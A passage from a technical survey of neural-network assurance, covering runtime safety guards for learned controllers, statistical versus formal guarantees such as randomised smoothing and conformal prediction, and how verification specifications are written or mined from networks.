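If several invariants are stored, the runtime check accepts a predicted next state that lies in any of them. Zhu and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each benchmark. The table gives six of the results. Overhead is the extra running time compared with the unguarded network, and the last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settles.

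| Benchmark | Variables | Failures without guard | Interventions | Overhead | Steps, guarded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre cooling | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.69% | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum, 23-degree limit | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
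| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The guards prevented every violation in simulations that used the same model of the environment as the proofs. They also kept most of the network's performance advantage. The pole on the cart would take almost three times as long to settle under the program alone, but the program took over from the network in fewer than 0.04% of decisions.

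A guard can intervene often without being too cautious. In the platoon, the network often proposed another unsafe action immediately after a correction, so the guard intervened several times in a row. Every state in which it intervened was unsafe. On the oscillator, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision and the rest were needless. Zhu and colleagues attribute the needless ones to the penalty for unsafe states. The oscillator's network made so many unsafe decisions that the search favoured safety over similarity to the network.

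Engineers can also synthesise a new guard when the environment or the safety rules change, instead of retraining the network. After the pendulum became 0.3 kg heavier, its network failed in 77 of the 1,000 runs. A new guard took 581 seconds to synthesise, compared with at least 1,500 seconds to train a network of that size, and it prevented all the failures, intervening 8,748 times. When the steering task gained an obstacle that was absent from the network's training, the new guard kept the system safe but intervened more often, 108,320 times or in about 2% of all decisions.

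### Invariants in many dimensions

The search for an invariant is the hardest part of the method to scale up. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has up to 15 terms, and the solver has to find a coefficient for each. The eight-car platoon has 16 variables, so a polynomial of degree 4 has up to 4,845 terms, and one of degree 8 has up to 735,471.

Zhu and colleagues measured how an invariant's degree affects the time needed to find and verify it. For the platoon, they found and verified an invariant of degree 2 in 173 seconds and one of degree 4 in 540 seconds, but found none of degree 8 within two hours. They could not use the lowest degree for every task, however, because two hours were not enough to find an adequate invariant of degree 2 for the pendulum or the steering task. Degree 4 took less than 25 seconds for each.

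A higher degree lets the invariant follow the boundary of the safe states more closely, which makes the guard more permissive. For the pendulum, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. These counts come from a separate experiment and are far higher than the 65 in the table, so only the comparison between degrees is informative. On the steering task, the same change reduced interventions by only 4% but raised the overhead from 7% to 27%, because the guard must evaluate the polynomial at every step.

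Aegis, the system described in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, avoids evaluating a polynomial while the system runs. For a quadcopter with attitude angle η and angular velocity ω, its guard first computes a safe command

κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω.

The guard replaces the network's command with κ if the two differ by more than 0.59. For the same quadcopter, Zhu and colleagues' method produces a guard that predicts the next state and then evaluates a 15-term polynomial.

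Aegis uses counterexample-guided synthesis to find the coefficients in κ. To minimise needless interventions, it sets the threshold of 0.59 by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for quantities that are slow to measure. On eight control systems, its guards corrected every unsafe command. Compared with the earlier guards, they reduced the time overhead by a factor of 2.2, the memory overhead by a factor of 3.9, and the frequency of interventions by an average factor of 1.5. The synthesis was also three times as fast.

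The threshold affects safety as well as permissiveness, which the one-dimensional example makes clear. Suppose a guard accepts any u within τ of the backup action −0.1x. Then

|x′| ≤ 0.9|x| + τ + 0.5,

and the system is certain to stay within 10 only if τ ≤ 0.5. With τ = 1.2, the guard would accept u = 0.2 at x = 10, and the next state could be 10.7. A safety proof for the backup program is therefore not enough for a guard of this kind, because the proof also has to take the threshold into account.

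The example also suggests that a threshold does not always make a guard more permissive. At x = 7.5 the backup action is −0.75, which is 1.15 away from the proposed action u = 0.4. A guard with τ = 0.5 would override the proposed action, although the check based on |x| ≤ 10 accepts it. Aegis's reduction in interventions is therefore an experimental result for particular systems.

### Guards that change during learning

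A guard synthesised after training cannot prevent accidents during training, when the network may try dangerous actions on a real machine. Anderson (2023) notes in *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* that a guard used during training has to be safe for every network that training produces. Verifying each of these networks would take far too long. A fixed guard could protect them all, but if it is too cautious, it will stop the network from trying actions that would earn more reward.

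Revel, introduced by Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, updates the guard as the network learns. It repeats three steps:

1. Lift: combine the current verified program with a network, so that the program guards the network.
2. Update: improve the combined controller by gradient steps while the guard keeps it safe.
3. Project: find a new program that imitates the improved controller as closely as possible and has a safety proof.

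Only the programs go through verification, never the network.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the network learns to earn more reward by steering very gently. The program that imitates it best might be u = −0.04x, but the projection has to reject this program because it could take the system from x = 10 to 10.1. The projection could instead return u = −0.05x, for which |x| ≤ 10 is an invariant with no margin, since 0.95 × 10 + 0.5 = 10. The guard in the next round of training would then have a backup program closer to the network's own behaviour.

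Anderson and colleagues compared Revel with Constrained Policy Optimization, which treats safety as a constraint during training but gives no formal proof of safety. Revel kept exploration safe in many settings where the other method did not. It could also find controllers that performed better than those from earlier verified methods. Its guarantee holds in every case that the model of the environment covers, but engineers need that model before training starts.

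SPICE, which Anderson presents for environments that nobody has modelled in advance, learns the model from the data that it collects. It then computes a weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition that ensures a given result. Suppose the model learned for the one-dimensional system is x′ = x + u + e, with an error e of at most 0.5. The condition for the next state to be safe is then

−9.5 − x ≤ u ≤ 9.5 − x.

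At x = 7.5, the condition allows any action from −17 to 2. If the network outputs 2.6, SPICE projects it to the nearest allowed action, 2. SPICE needs no separate backup program and changes the network's action no more than the condition requires.

The calculation covers a limited number of future steps, called the safety horizon. An action may therefore satisfy every condition within the horizon and still lead to a state that makes a later violation unavoidable. The learned model may also be wrong, so SPICE offers safety with high probability instead of certainty. In Anderson's experiments, SPICE was safer than earlier methods that used neural networks to model safe behaviour, and its performance was comparable. He found Revel and SPICE hard to scale to complex environments, and he developed a third method. It handles more of these environments by relying on neural networks for safety, but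 its guarantees are weaker.

A guard can also allow for uncertainty about the probabilities of different outcomes. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build guards from sets of possible transition probabilities. If an action leads to a crash with a probability somewhere between 1% and 4%, the guard uses 4%. To count as safe, the system must satisfy a temporal-logic formula with at least a chosen probability in the worst case. They prove that their guard accepts exactly the controllers that meet this requirement, so it never restricts a controller that is safe under the stated uncertainty. When the probability sets come from samples of the environment, the guarantee holds only with high confidence.

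### Leaving the guard off where the network is provably safe

Guards with more complicated specifications can slow a system down much more than the polynomials do. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a task called Particle World, where an agent must avoid obstacles as it moves around a two-dimensional space. They trained more than 250 agents and selected the best five. None collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs on which each would collide.

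A guard based on temporal logic eliminated the collisions. It overrode 5% to 11% of the actions but had to check every action against 1,000 formulas, and episodes took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as without it. This overhead would be too much for many robots that have to react in real time. It is not directly comparable with the few per cent that Zhu and colleagues report, because the specifications and tasks differ.

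Corsi and colleagues reduced the overhead by combining the guard with the kind of verification that the first view relies on. A verifier that cannot prove a network safe everywhere may still prove it safe on part of the input space, and the guard can stay off there. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the verifier proves that the network's action lies between −3 and 3 whenever |x| ≤ 6. The next state is then within 6 + 3 + 0.5 = 9.5 of zero, which is inside the invariant |x| ≤ 10, so the guard only has to check actions when |x| is greater than 6.

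For Particle World, they first used a sampling method to divide the input space into boxes that appeared safe and boxes that did not. They then used Marabou, the verifier that Shmuel and Katz extended, to check the boxes that appeared safe, and reclassified any box with a counterexample as unsafe. This left about 60,000 unsafe boxes. Checking whether the current input lies in one of them would have taken too long, so they used a clustering algorithm to merge neighbouring boxes into fewer, larger ones. The merged boxes may include some safe inputs, in which case the guard runs more often than necessary, but the system remains safe.

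The verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors, and engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the agent. As a result, the guard was active for only 29% to 45% of the decisions, and the computing time fell to 13 to 22 times that of the unguarded agent. The method still needs a model of the environment.

On a second task, in which a robot navigates an unknown arena using only its own sensors, the full guard added less overhead than on the first. It took 4.4 to 4.8 times the computing time of the unguarded robot, while the partial guard took 1.5 to 3.6 times. For three of the five robots, the partial guard was active less than 4% of the time. However, Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou check on this task to save time. The regions where the guard stayed off had been checked only by sampling, so the safety guarantee there is probabilistic.

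## The case for statistical evidence instead of proof

Corsi and colleagues accepted a probabilistic guarantee on their second robot task because running the verifier would have taken too long. Supporters of the fourth view of assurance think engineers should often choose this kind of guarantee from the start. To get one, engineers run the network on sampled inputs and bound the probability that it fails, without trying to prove that it never does.

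Advocates of statistical evidence point first to how little the proofs cover. The VGG-16 proofs of 2026, for example, hold only for small regions around particular images. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) argues that formal verification often leaves out much of what can happen to a real input, and that its computing demands make it "impractical for large-scale models". In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues claim that their sampling method gives "strong probabilistic assurances in regions where deterministic methods are computationally intractable". The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, calls probabilistic guarantees "more feasible for complex systems".

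Sampling only requires running the network, so it works on networks of any size. It can also use the inputs that a system receives in service. A carmaker can record a million street scenes, though nobody can write a precondition that describes every one. Even certified training relies partly on sampling. Each proof covers one test image, and the estimate that about 64% of new CIFAR-10 images would also get a proof comes from a sample.

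Requiring less than worst-case robustness may also preserve accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares resisting every perturbation with resisting all but a small share ρ of them. Resisting every perturbation can lower ordinary accuracy and require arbitrarily many training examples. For some classes of problem, the relaxed requirement takes no more examples than ordinary learning and barely lowers accuracy, however small ρ is.

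### Counting failures

Suppose an evaluator draws inputs independently from some distribution, and the network fails on a share p of that distribution. The probability that n trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A network that fails at least 0.1% of the time would pass all 3,000 trials with probability at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0497. If the evaluator sees no failure, the failure rate is therefore below 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

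The formula does not depend on the number of weights or inputs, but it holds only if the trials are independent, they come from the distribution that the system will meet in use, and the evaluator recognises every failure. If engineers retrain the network after a failure, they need fresh trials, because the old ones influenced the new network.

Seven of Zhu and colleagues' networks never failed in 1,000 runs. If the starting states were independent draws, the bound above puts each network's failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The Particle World agents had no collisions in 100 trials, which only puts their collision rate below about 3%. This is consistent with a verifier then finding inputs on which each of them would collide.

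### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to protect against every small change to an input, including changes an attacker chooses. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every value in x.

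Suppose f returns class A on the noisy input with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g returns A for every changed input x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The theorem holds for any f, but its guarantee applies only to g.

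With two classes, the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, it is 0.64. Changing the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers with the same p_A, the one that loses most from this move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its probability of returning A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

A change of length 0.5 lowers this probability from 0.90 to 0.61, so A keeps its majority. A change of length 0.64 lowers it to one half. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A and p_B alone cannot justify a larger radius.

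Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so an evaluator estimates a lower bound by sampling, and the certificate has a small probability of being wrong. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows an error probability of 0.1%. Even if the network classifies every copy the same way, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.9993, which limits R to about 3.2σ. Certifying larger radii therefore requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

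The table gives results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Results at radius 0 are accuracy on unchanged images. The denoising method, from Carlini and colleagues, first cleans the noisy image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise.

| Method | Reported by | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, best noise for each radius above 0 | Cohen and colleagues | 57–67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
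| Denoising, σ = 0.5 | Sun and colleagues | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Denoising, σ = 1.0 | Sun and colleagues | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise chosen for each image | Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The last method is Sun and colleagues' own. A second smoothed network sets the noise level, and the certificate holds only as far as that level stays the same. At radii 0.5 to 1.5, the method beats an earlier one with variable noise but does worse than a fixed noise level of 0.5. Its advantage is that it certifies some images at every radius in the table without losing much accuracy at small radii.

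The denoiser and classifier in these experiments together have 857 million parameters, about six times as many as VGG-16. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, standard smoothing took 14 seconds per certificate on one graphics processor.

Smoothing does less well when every pixel can change. Covering all changes of up to 2/255 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values takes a ball of radius slightly more than 0.43. Sun and colleagues report 57.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for the denoising method, while certified training gives proofs for about 64.6% of images against the 2/255 changes. Changes of up to 8/255 need a radius of about 1.74. Smoothing with σ = 1.0 certifies about 7% of images at radius 1.75, while certified training reaches 35% for the 8/255 changes. The comparison suggests that smoothing's main advantage is scale, although the networks were not optimised for the same kind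 of change.

### Output sets from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses sampled outputs to construct a set that contains a new output with a stated probability. An evaluator chooses a region of inputs and a distribution over it, draws m inputs and runs the network on each. Every output gets a score, such as the largest deviation of any of its numbers from a chosen centre. The set consists of all possible outputs that score no higher than the ℓ-th smallest of the m scores.

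With confidence 1 − B over the draw of the sample, a new input stays within the limit with probability above 1 − ε. B is the probability of seeing at most m − ℓ failures in m independent trials that each fail with probability ε. Hashemi and colleagues use m = 8,000, ℓ = 7,999 and ε = 0.001, which gives a confidence of 99.7%. With ℓ = m, B is (1 − ε)ᵐ, the formula for trials without a failure. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) shows that, in its setting, this guarantee is equivalent to that of scenario optimisation, another sampling method.

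The scores must be independent, and the new input must come from the same distribution as the sample. For the two-input network of the earlier sections, with inputs spread evenly over the square, the second-largest of 8,000 outputs would typically be about 1.999. This is far tighter than the sound upper bound of 3 from zonotopes or linear bounds. But the true maximum is 2, so the conformal set leaves out some outputs the network can produce.

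Hashemi and colleagues apply the method to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. One network sorts the 691,200 pixels of a street scene into 12 classes, so each output contains 8.3 million numbers. Certifying each pixel separately with an error of 0.1% would be useless, because the errors could add up to far more than 100%. A single score for the whole output avoids this problem, but a box around so many numbers can be very loose.

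They therefore draw another 4,000 outputs, compress them to their main directions of variation and form the smallest convex shape that contains them. A step called the clipping block replaces each new output with the nearest point in this shape. Conformal prediction then bounds only the error from compression and clipping, and adding this bound to the shape as a margin gives the final set. Verification took 18.3 minutes on average for the street-scene network, which has 12.5 million parameters. For a network of 66 million parameters, verification with a simple box built from 921 samples took 3.5 minutes, with a coverage level of 99% instead of 99.9%.

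The verifiers NNV and n2v both offer conformal prediction. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a complement to sound analysis for networks that exact methods cannot handle. The running time of conformal prediction depends on how long the network takes to run, whatever the architecture.

### When the inputs come from somewhere else

A small change to the two-input network shows what these guarantees leave out. Add the term

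100 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.99)

to y. The term is zero except in a tiny corner of the input square. At (1, 1) it raises the output from 2 to 3, which breaks the limit of 2.5. Only about three in a million evenly distributed inputs cause a violation, so 3,000 random trials would miss them all about 99% of the time. The evaluator's claim of a failure rate below 0.1% would be correct, but an adversary who enters (1, 1) would cause a failure every time.

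The same happens without an adversary if the system moves to a different environment. If both inputs are now spread evenly between 0.99 and 1, the failure rate rises to about 12%. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses robust conformal inference, which enlarges the output set to allow for a limited shift. Engineers still have to decide in advance how large a shift to allow.

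Hashemi and colleagues' method has this limitation too. They define a pixel as robust if no allowed perturbation changes its label, but their guarantee covers only perturbations drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Smoothing avoids this limitation because the evaluator samples noise that the system itself adds, so the theorem still holds when an attacker chooses a change within the radius. Even so, if each certificate has an error probability of 0.1%, one false certificate among 1,000 would be unsurprising.

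### SobolBox

SobolBox, which came twelfth in the 2026 verification competition, searches for violations more systematically than random sampling. It spreads test points evenly over the input region, then runs optimisers from those with the most extreme outputs. If the output range it finds stays within the specification, it returns "unsat", meaning that no violation exists. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these results "high-confidence but unsound" in the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

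They are unsound because the search can underestimate the true output range, whereas abstract interpretation encloses all of it. On the modified network, an optimiser could climb to the edge where x₁ = 1. The output there is 2 for every x₂ up to 0.99, so nothing guides the search towards the corner. If it stopped on this flat stretch, it would take 2 as the maximum and wrongly return "unsat".

SobolBox also doesn't quantify its "high confidence". The formula for 3,000 trials does not apply, because evenly spaced points and optimisation steps are not independent random draws. The competition's scoring doesn't entirely rule out "unsat" answers given without proof. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one gains, so guessing "unsat" gains points on average if fewer than one answer in 16 is wrong. The organisers can penalise a wrong "unsat" only if some tool produces a valid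 counterexample.

### Probabilistic abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation can also track how likely values are, not just which are possible. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) illustrates this with a layer whose two units both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Each input is a whole number from −3 to 3, with equal probabilities. The abstract domain records only the probabilities that a value is negative, zero or positive, which for each input are 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. The analysis gives a probability of 4/7 that both units are zero and 3/7 that both are positive.

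To apply the layer, the analysis has to turn these three probabilities back into a distribution over numbers, which it does by spreading each category's probability evenly over the values in it. This operation is a Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which replaces the concretisation γ. The result is exact here because the inputs were evenly distributed.

With other distributions, the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Suppose each input is independently −3 or 1, with probability ½ each. The sum is positive only if both are 1, so the true probability is ¼. The abstraction records "negative ½, positive ½", and spreading these probabilities evenly gives an estimate of 5/12. If the values are −1 and 3 instead, the abstraction and the estimate are the same, but the true probability is ¾.

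Zhang and Wiklicky call the framework "not safe" and say it describes the average case. It keeps the layer-by-layer structure of abstract interpretation and adds probabilities, but it loses soundness and does not provide the confidence level that sampling does.

### Rare failures and the demand for a worst case

Researchers who want proof reply that safety often depends on the events that samples miss. The NSF workshop report acknowledges that probabilistic methods may overlook rare events. A failure rate of 0.1% would still allow 1,000 failures in a million uses. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. On one machine, that would take about 35 days if each trial is a one-millisecond run of a small network, or 95 years if each is a journey that takes a second to simulate.

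The workshop report also warns that even unlikely mistakes cause difficulties for systems that rely on traditional verification. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, may need to state the worst a component can do. The proof for a guard, for example, requires every step to stay inside the invariant. If each step had an independent 99.9% chance of staying inside, the chance of staying inside for 1,000 steps, which the steering controller takes in ten seconds, would be about 37%.

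Proof may also scale to large networks better than the case for statistical evidence suggests. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certifies image classifiers with one to two billion parameters, without sampling. It uses a Lipschitz bound K, which limits the change in a network's output to K times the change in its input. If a two-class network's score is 0.6 and its sign decides the class, no input change smaller than 0.6/K can alter the answer. Multiplying the bounds of separate layers usually makes K far too large, since ten layers with a bound of 2 each give 1,024. *LipNeXt* avoids this by building every layer to have a bound of 1, so the product is also 1.

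On ImageNet, this improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at radius 1. The certificates still cover only local robustness around given images, and engineers must build and train the network in this special form. For a large network that already exists, sampling may be the only practical option.

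## Where the specification comes from

All four views of assurance depend on a specification. Even an evaluator who only counts failures needs one to recognise a failure. If engineers overlook a dangerous case when writing the specification, the system can still fail even after a verifier proves that it meets every requirement they wrote down.

For a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, the specification might be that it reports a pedestrian whenever the image shows one. The precondition would have to be a constraint on pixel values that holds for all pictures of pedestrians and no others, and nobody knows how to write one. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue that specifying such a task on its inputs is no easier than programming a solution directly. Researchers have therefore tried to get specifications from labelled examples, the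 trained network, the system around it and, most recently, language models.

### Local and global robustness

Local robustness became the default specification because it needs only a labelled example and a distance. Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the inputs the network will receive in operation, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example. A script can generate these regions for any classifier, without anyone having to define classes such as "pedestrian".

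These regions cover very little. Geng and colleagues found that any two images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, differ by considerably more than 0.05 in at least one pixel. The 2021 verification competition let each pixel of these images change by at most 0.05, so a region of this size around one image contains no other MNIST image of the same digit.

Larger regions can be impossible to verify. For one handwritten 1 in the test set, the network classified an altered copy of the nearest training image as an 8, and that copy was closer to the training image than the test image was. A region around the training image large enough to include the test image would also include the altered copy, so no sound verifier could prove the network robust across it. Geng and colleagues reported that regions around the training images covered 0% of the test images.

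Global robustness does away with the reference image and requires the same answer for every pair of nearby inputs:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ implies class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

Taken literally, this rules out any useful classifier. The answer must change somewhere between two inputs with different answers, and inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close. Athavale and colleagues therefore consider only confident answers, where confidence is the probability the network assigns to its chosen class. An earlier definition requires that if the network is confident at x, every nearby x′ gets the same answer, while their definition requires this only if the network is also confident at x′.

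Suppose a classifier takes one input, x, and chooses class A if x is positive and class B if x is negative, with confidence 1/(1 + exp(−4|x|)). Inputs count as nearby if they differ by at most 0.1. Under the earlier definition, every confident input must be at least 0.1 from the boundary at zero, so the property holds only if the confidence threshold is about 60% or more. Under the newer definition, a distance of 0.05 is enough, so the property holds with a threshold of 55%.

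Global robustness is harder to verify because it compares two runs of the network. For the two-input network of the earlier sections, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), linear bounds put each output in [0, 3], so analyzing the two runs separately shows only that their outputs differ by at most 3. Tracking the difference between the runs gives a much tighter bound. If the inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, the input to each ReLU differs by at most 0.2, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4.

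Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, tracks this difference with an additional zonotope. The previous best method handled 15 ReLUs, while TwoSafe scales to networks with 500 ReLUs in a layer or six layers of 50, and to 561 inputs. These networks are still far smaller than the image classifiers for which verifiers prove local robustness.

Even global robustness does not require any answer to be correct. A network that confidently labelled every pedestrian as a lamp post could satisfy it. It also applies to images of random noise that no camera would produce, so a network can violate it in ways that make no practical difference.

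### A language for specifications

Properties that compare two runs also exposed a weakness in how researchers write specifications. Verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, and the property from a separate file written in VNN-LIB. This second file describes a violation, and the verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

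In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) find four faults in version 1.0 of the language. It had no formal syntax, so developers of verifiers implemented incompatible variants. It could refer to only one network, with one input array and one output array. Users could not state which type of number the verifier should assume. It also had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a verifier checks what the file specifies.

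Users of VNN-LIB 1.0 had to merge two copies of a network into one ONNX file to compare two runs. The verifier then could not share bounds between the copies, and it checked the merged file instead of the network that would be deployed. Specifications were also very long. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property for small images that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

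Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. It lets users declare several networks and name their inputs and outputs. The core of a query about the difference of 0.4 looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,2])
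  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))
(assert (> (- B[0,0] D[0,0]) 0.4))
```

Further assertions would keep A and C in the input square and within 0.1 of each other. The phrase "equal-to f" declares that g is the same network as f, so the verifier can reuse the bounds it computes for f. A similar phrase, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Users can also declare and constrain values inside the network.

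Defining what a query means was difficult because ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation explains the convolution operator in a single sentence. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a list of things that any network format must supply, such as its numeric types and the function that each network computes. They checked the whole definition in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, but Ladner and colleagues report that tools fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered constructs they did not support.

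Cordeiro and colleagues think the problem goes beyond the query language. Engineers write the same property as a loss for training, again as a query for the verifier, and often a third time as an assumption in a proof about the surrounding system. Nothing ensures these versions agree, and researchers have found discrepancies even for simple robustness properties. Cordeiro and colleagues regard this as a programming-language problem and think engineers should write the property once, in terms they understand, and have a compiler produce the other versions. This would keep the versions consistent, but engineers would still have to decide which property to write.

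### Properties mined from activation patterns

One proposal is to extract the property from the network itself. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) observe that a ReLU network's decisions depend largely on which of its ReLUs are on (have positive output), so they search for patterns of on and off ReLUs that guarantee a given network output.

Their example network begins with two ReLUs that receive x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. A second hidden layer and two output scores follow. Suppose the first ReLU is on and the second is off. The weights are such that the scores are then ½(x₁ − x₂) and −½(x₁ − x₂), so class 1 wins. The pattern therefore gives a precondition that people can read:

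x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 implies class 1.

The first of their two methods finds such a precondition from a single input:

1. Run the network on an input that gives the desired output, and record whether each ReLU is on or off.
2. Starting with the last layer, drop the conditions on one layer at a time. After each step, ask a verifier whether the remaining conditions still guarantee the output.
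3. When dropping a layer breaks the guarantee, restore it and try to drop its ReLUs one by one.

For a collision-avoidance network with six layers of 50 ReLUs, this takes at most 56 calls to the verifier. But the resulting regions are often tiny, because they fix ReLUs in every layer up to a certain depth.

The second method uses only one layer. For many inputs, it records whether each ReLU in the layer is on or off and whether the output has the desired property, then trains a decision tree to predict the property from the ReLU states. Each path to a "yes" leaf is a candidate pattern. The verifier checks the candidate, and if it finds a counterexample, the method adds conditions on more ReLUs and tries again.

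Gopinath and colleagues applied this to one ACAS Xu network with 384,221 recorded inputs. Learning 25 patterns took four and a half minutes. A pattern in the fifth layer for "clear of conflict" matched 109,417 of the inputs. The verifier proved it only after two refinements, which fixed 48 of the layer's 50 ReLUs, so the proved version may match fewer inputs. The team also extracted 3,600 regions of the input space from the same pattern and proved them all, at about a minute each, but these regions contained only 5,532 of the recorded inputs.

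Gopinath and colleagues turned some of the patterns into ranges of distance, angle and speed, and aviation experts confirmed rules that nobody had written down before. The team also used the fifth-layer pattern as an intermediate step in a proof. Showing that a rule's precondition leads to the pattern took two minutes, and showing that the pattern leads to "clear of conflict" took five, compared with 31 minutes for the direct proof. Verifiers now settle most such properties in seconds, so the readable rules are probably the more lasting benefit.

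Geng and colleagues specify image classifiers with patterns of ReLUs that are on or off. For each digit, they run the network on all training images with that label and count how often each ReLU is on. With a threshold of 99%, the pattern includes a ReLU as "on" if it is on for at least 99% of the images, and as "off" if it is on for at most 1%. It leaves out all other ReLUs. Lowering the threshold adds more ReLUs to the pattern, so fewer images match all of it. On a network with four layers of 256 ReLUs, 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 match the pattern when the threshold is 100%, 959 when it is 99%, and 126 when it is 90%.

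Geng and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to prove that every input matching the 99% pattern for the digit 1 is classified as 1. That pattern covers 84% of the test images of 1, while regions around training images cover none. They also proved that no input can match the 99% patterns of two digits. With the 100% patterns, they could construct an input that matches both patterns for any two digits. A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), looks for patterns that constrain as few ReLUs as possible. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express all such patterns because it lets users refer to values inside the network.

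The 84% is the share of genuine 1s that match the pattern, not a measure of robustness. The network still misclassifies some altered images within 0.2 of one of the training images. The proof does not cover these images because they do not match the pattern its precondition requires. An attacker can still use them, so the proof protects a deployed system only if the system checks each image against the pattern and treats any that do not match as unproved, including the other 16% of genuine 1s.

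### Whether mined properties repeat the network's mistakes

A specification mined from a network's answers can include the network's mistakes. Suppose a network classifies pedestrians in dark coats as shadows. The mining method can extract the pattern that leads to "shadow" as a specification, and a verifier can prove that the network always gives this answer when the pattern occurs.

This objection applies fully to Gopinath and colleagues' decision trees, because they are trained on the network's answers rather than the correct ones. The researchers addressed this by showing the rules to experts. That works when the rules concern distances and speeds, but an expert can check little in a list of ReLUs inside an image classifier.

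Geng and colleagues are less exposed because they choose the images by their true labels. If the network gets many pedestrians in dark coats wrong, fewer ReLUs will agree often enough to enter the pattern for pedestrians, and the proof may fail. If it gets only a few wrong, those images will probably not match the pattern, and the proof will not cover them. Patterns and labels do sometimes conflict. Over all ten digits, 7,815 test images match the 99% pattern of their own digit and 24 match the pattern of another. Geng and colleagues show an image labelled 7 that matches a verified pattern for 1. They attribute such conflicts to noisy data, since people also find the images hard to tell apart. That may be right for digits, but it would be a less convincing explanation for a network that had learned a real error.

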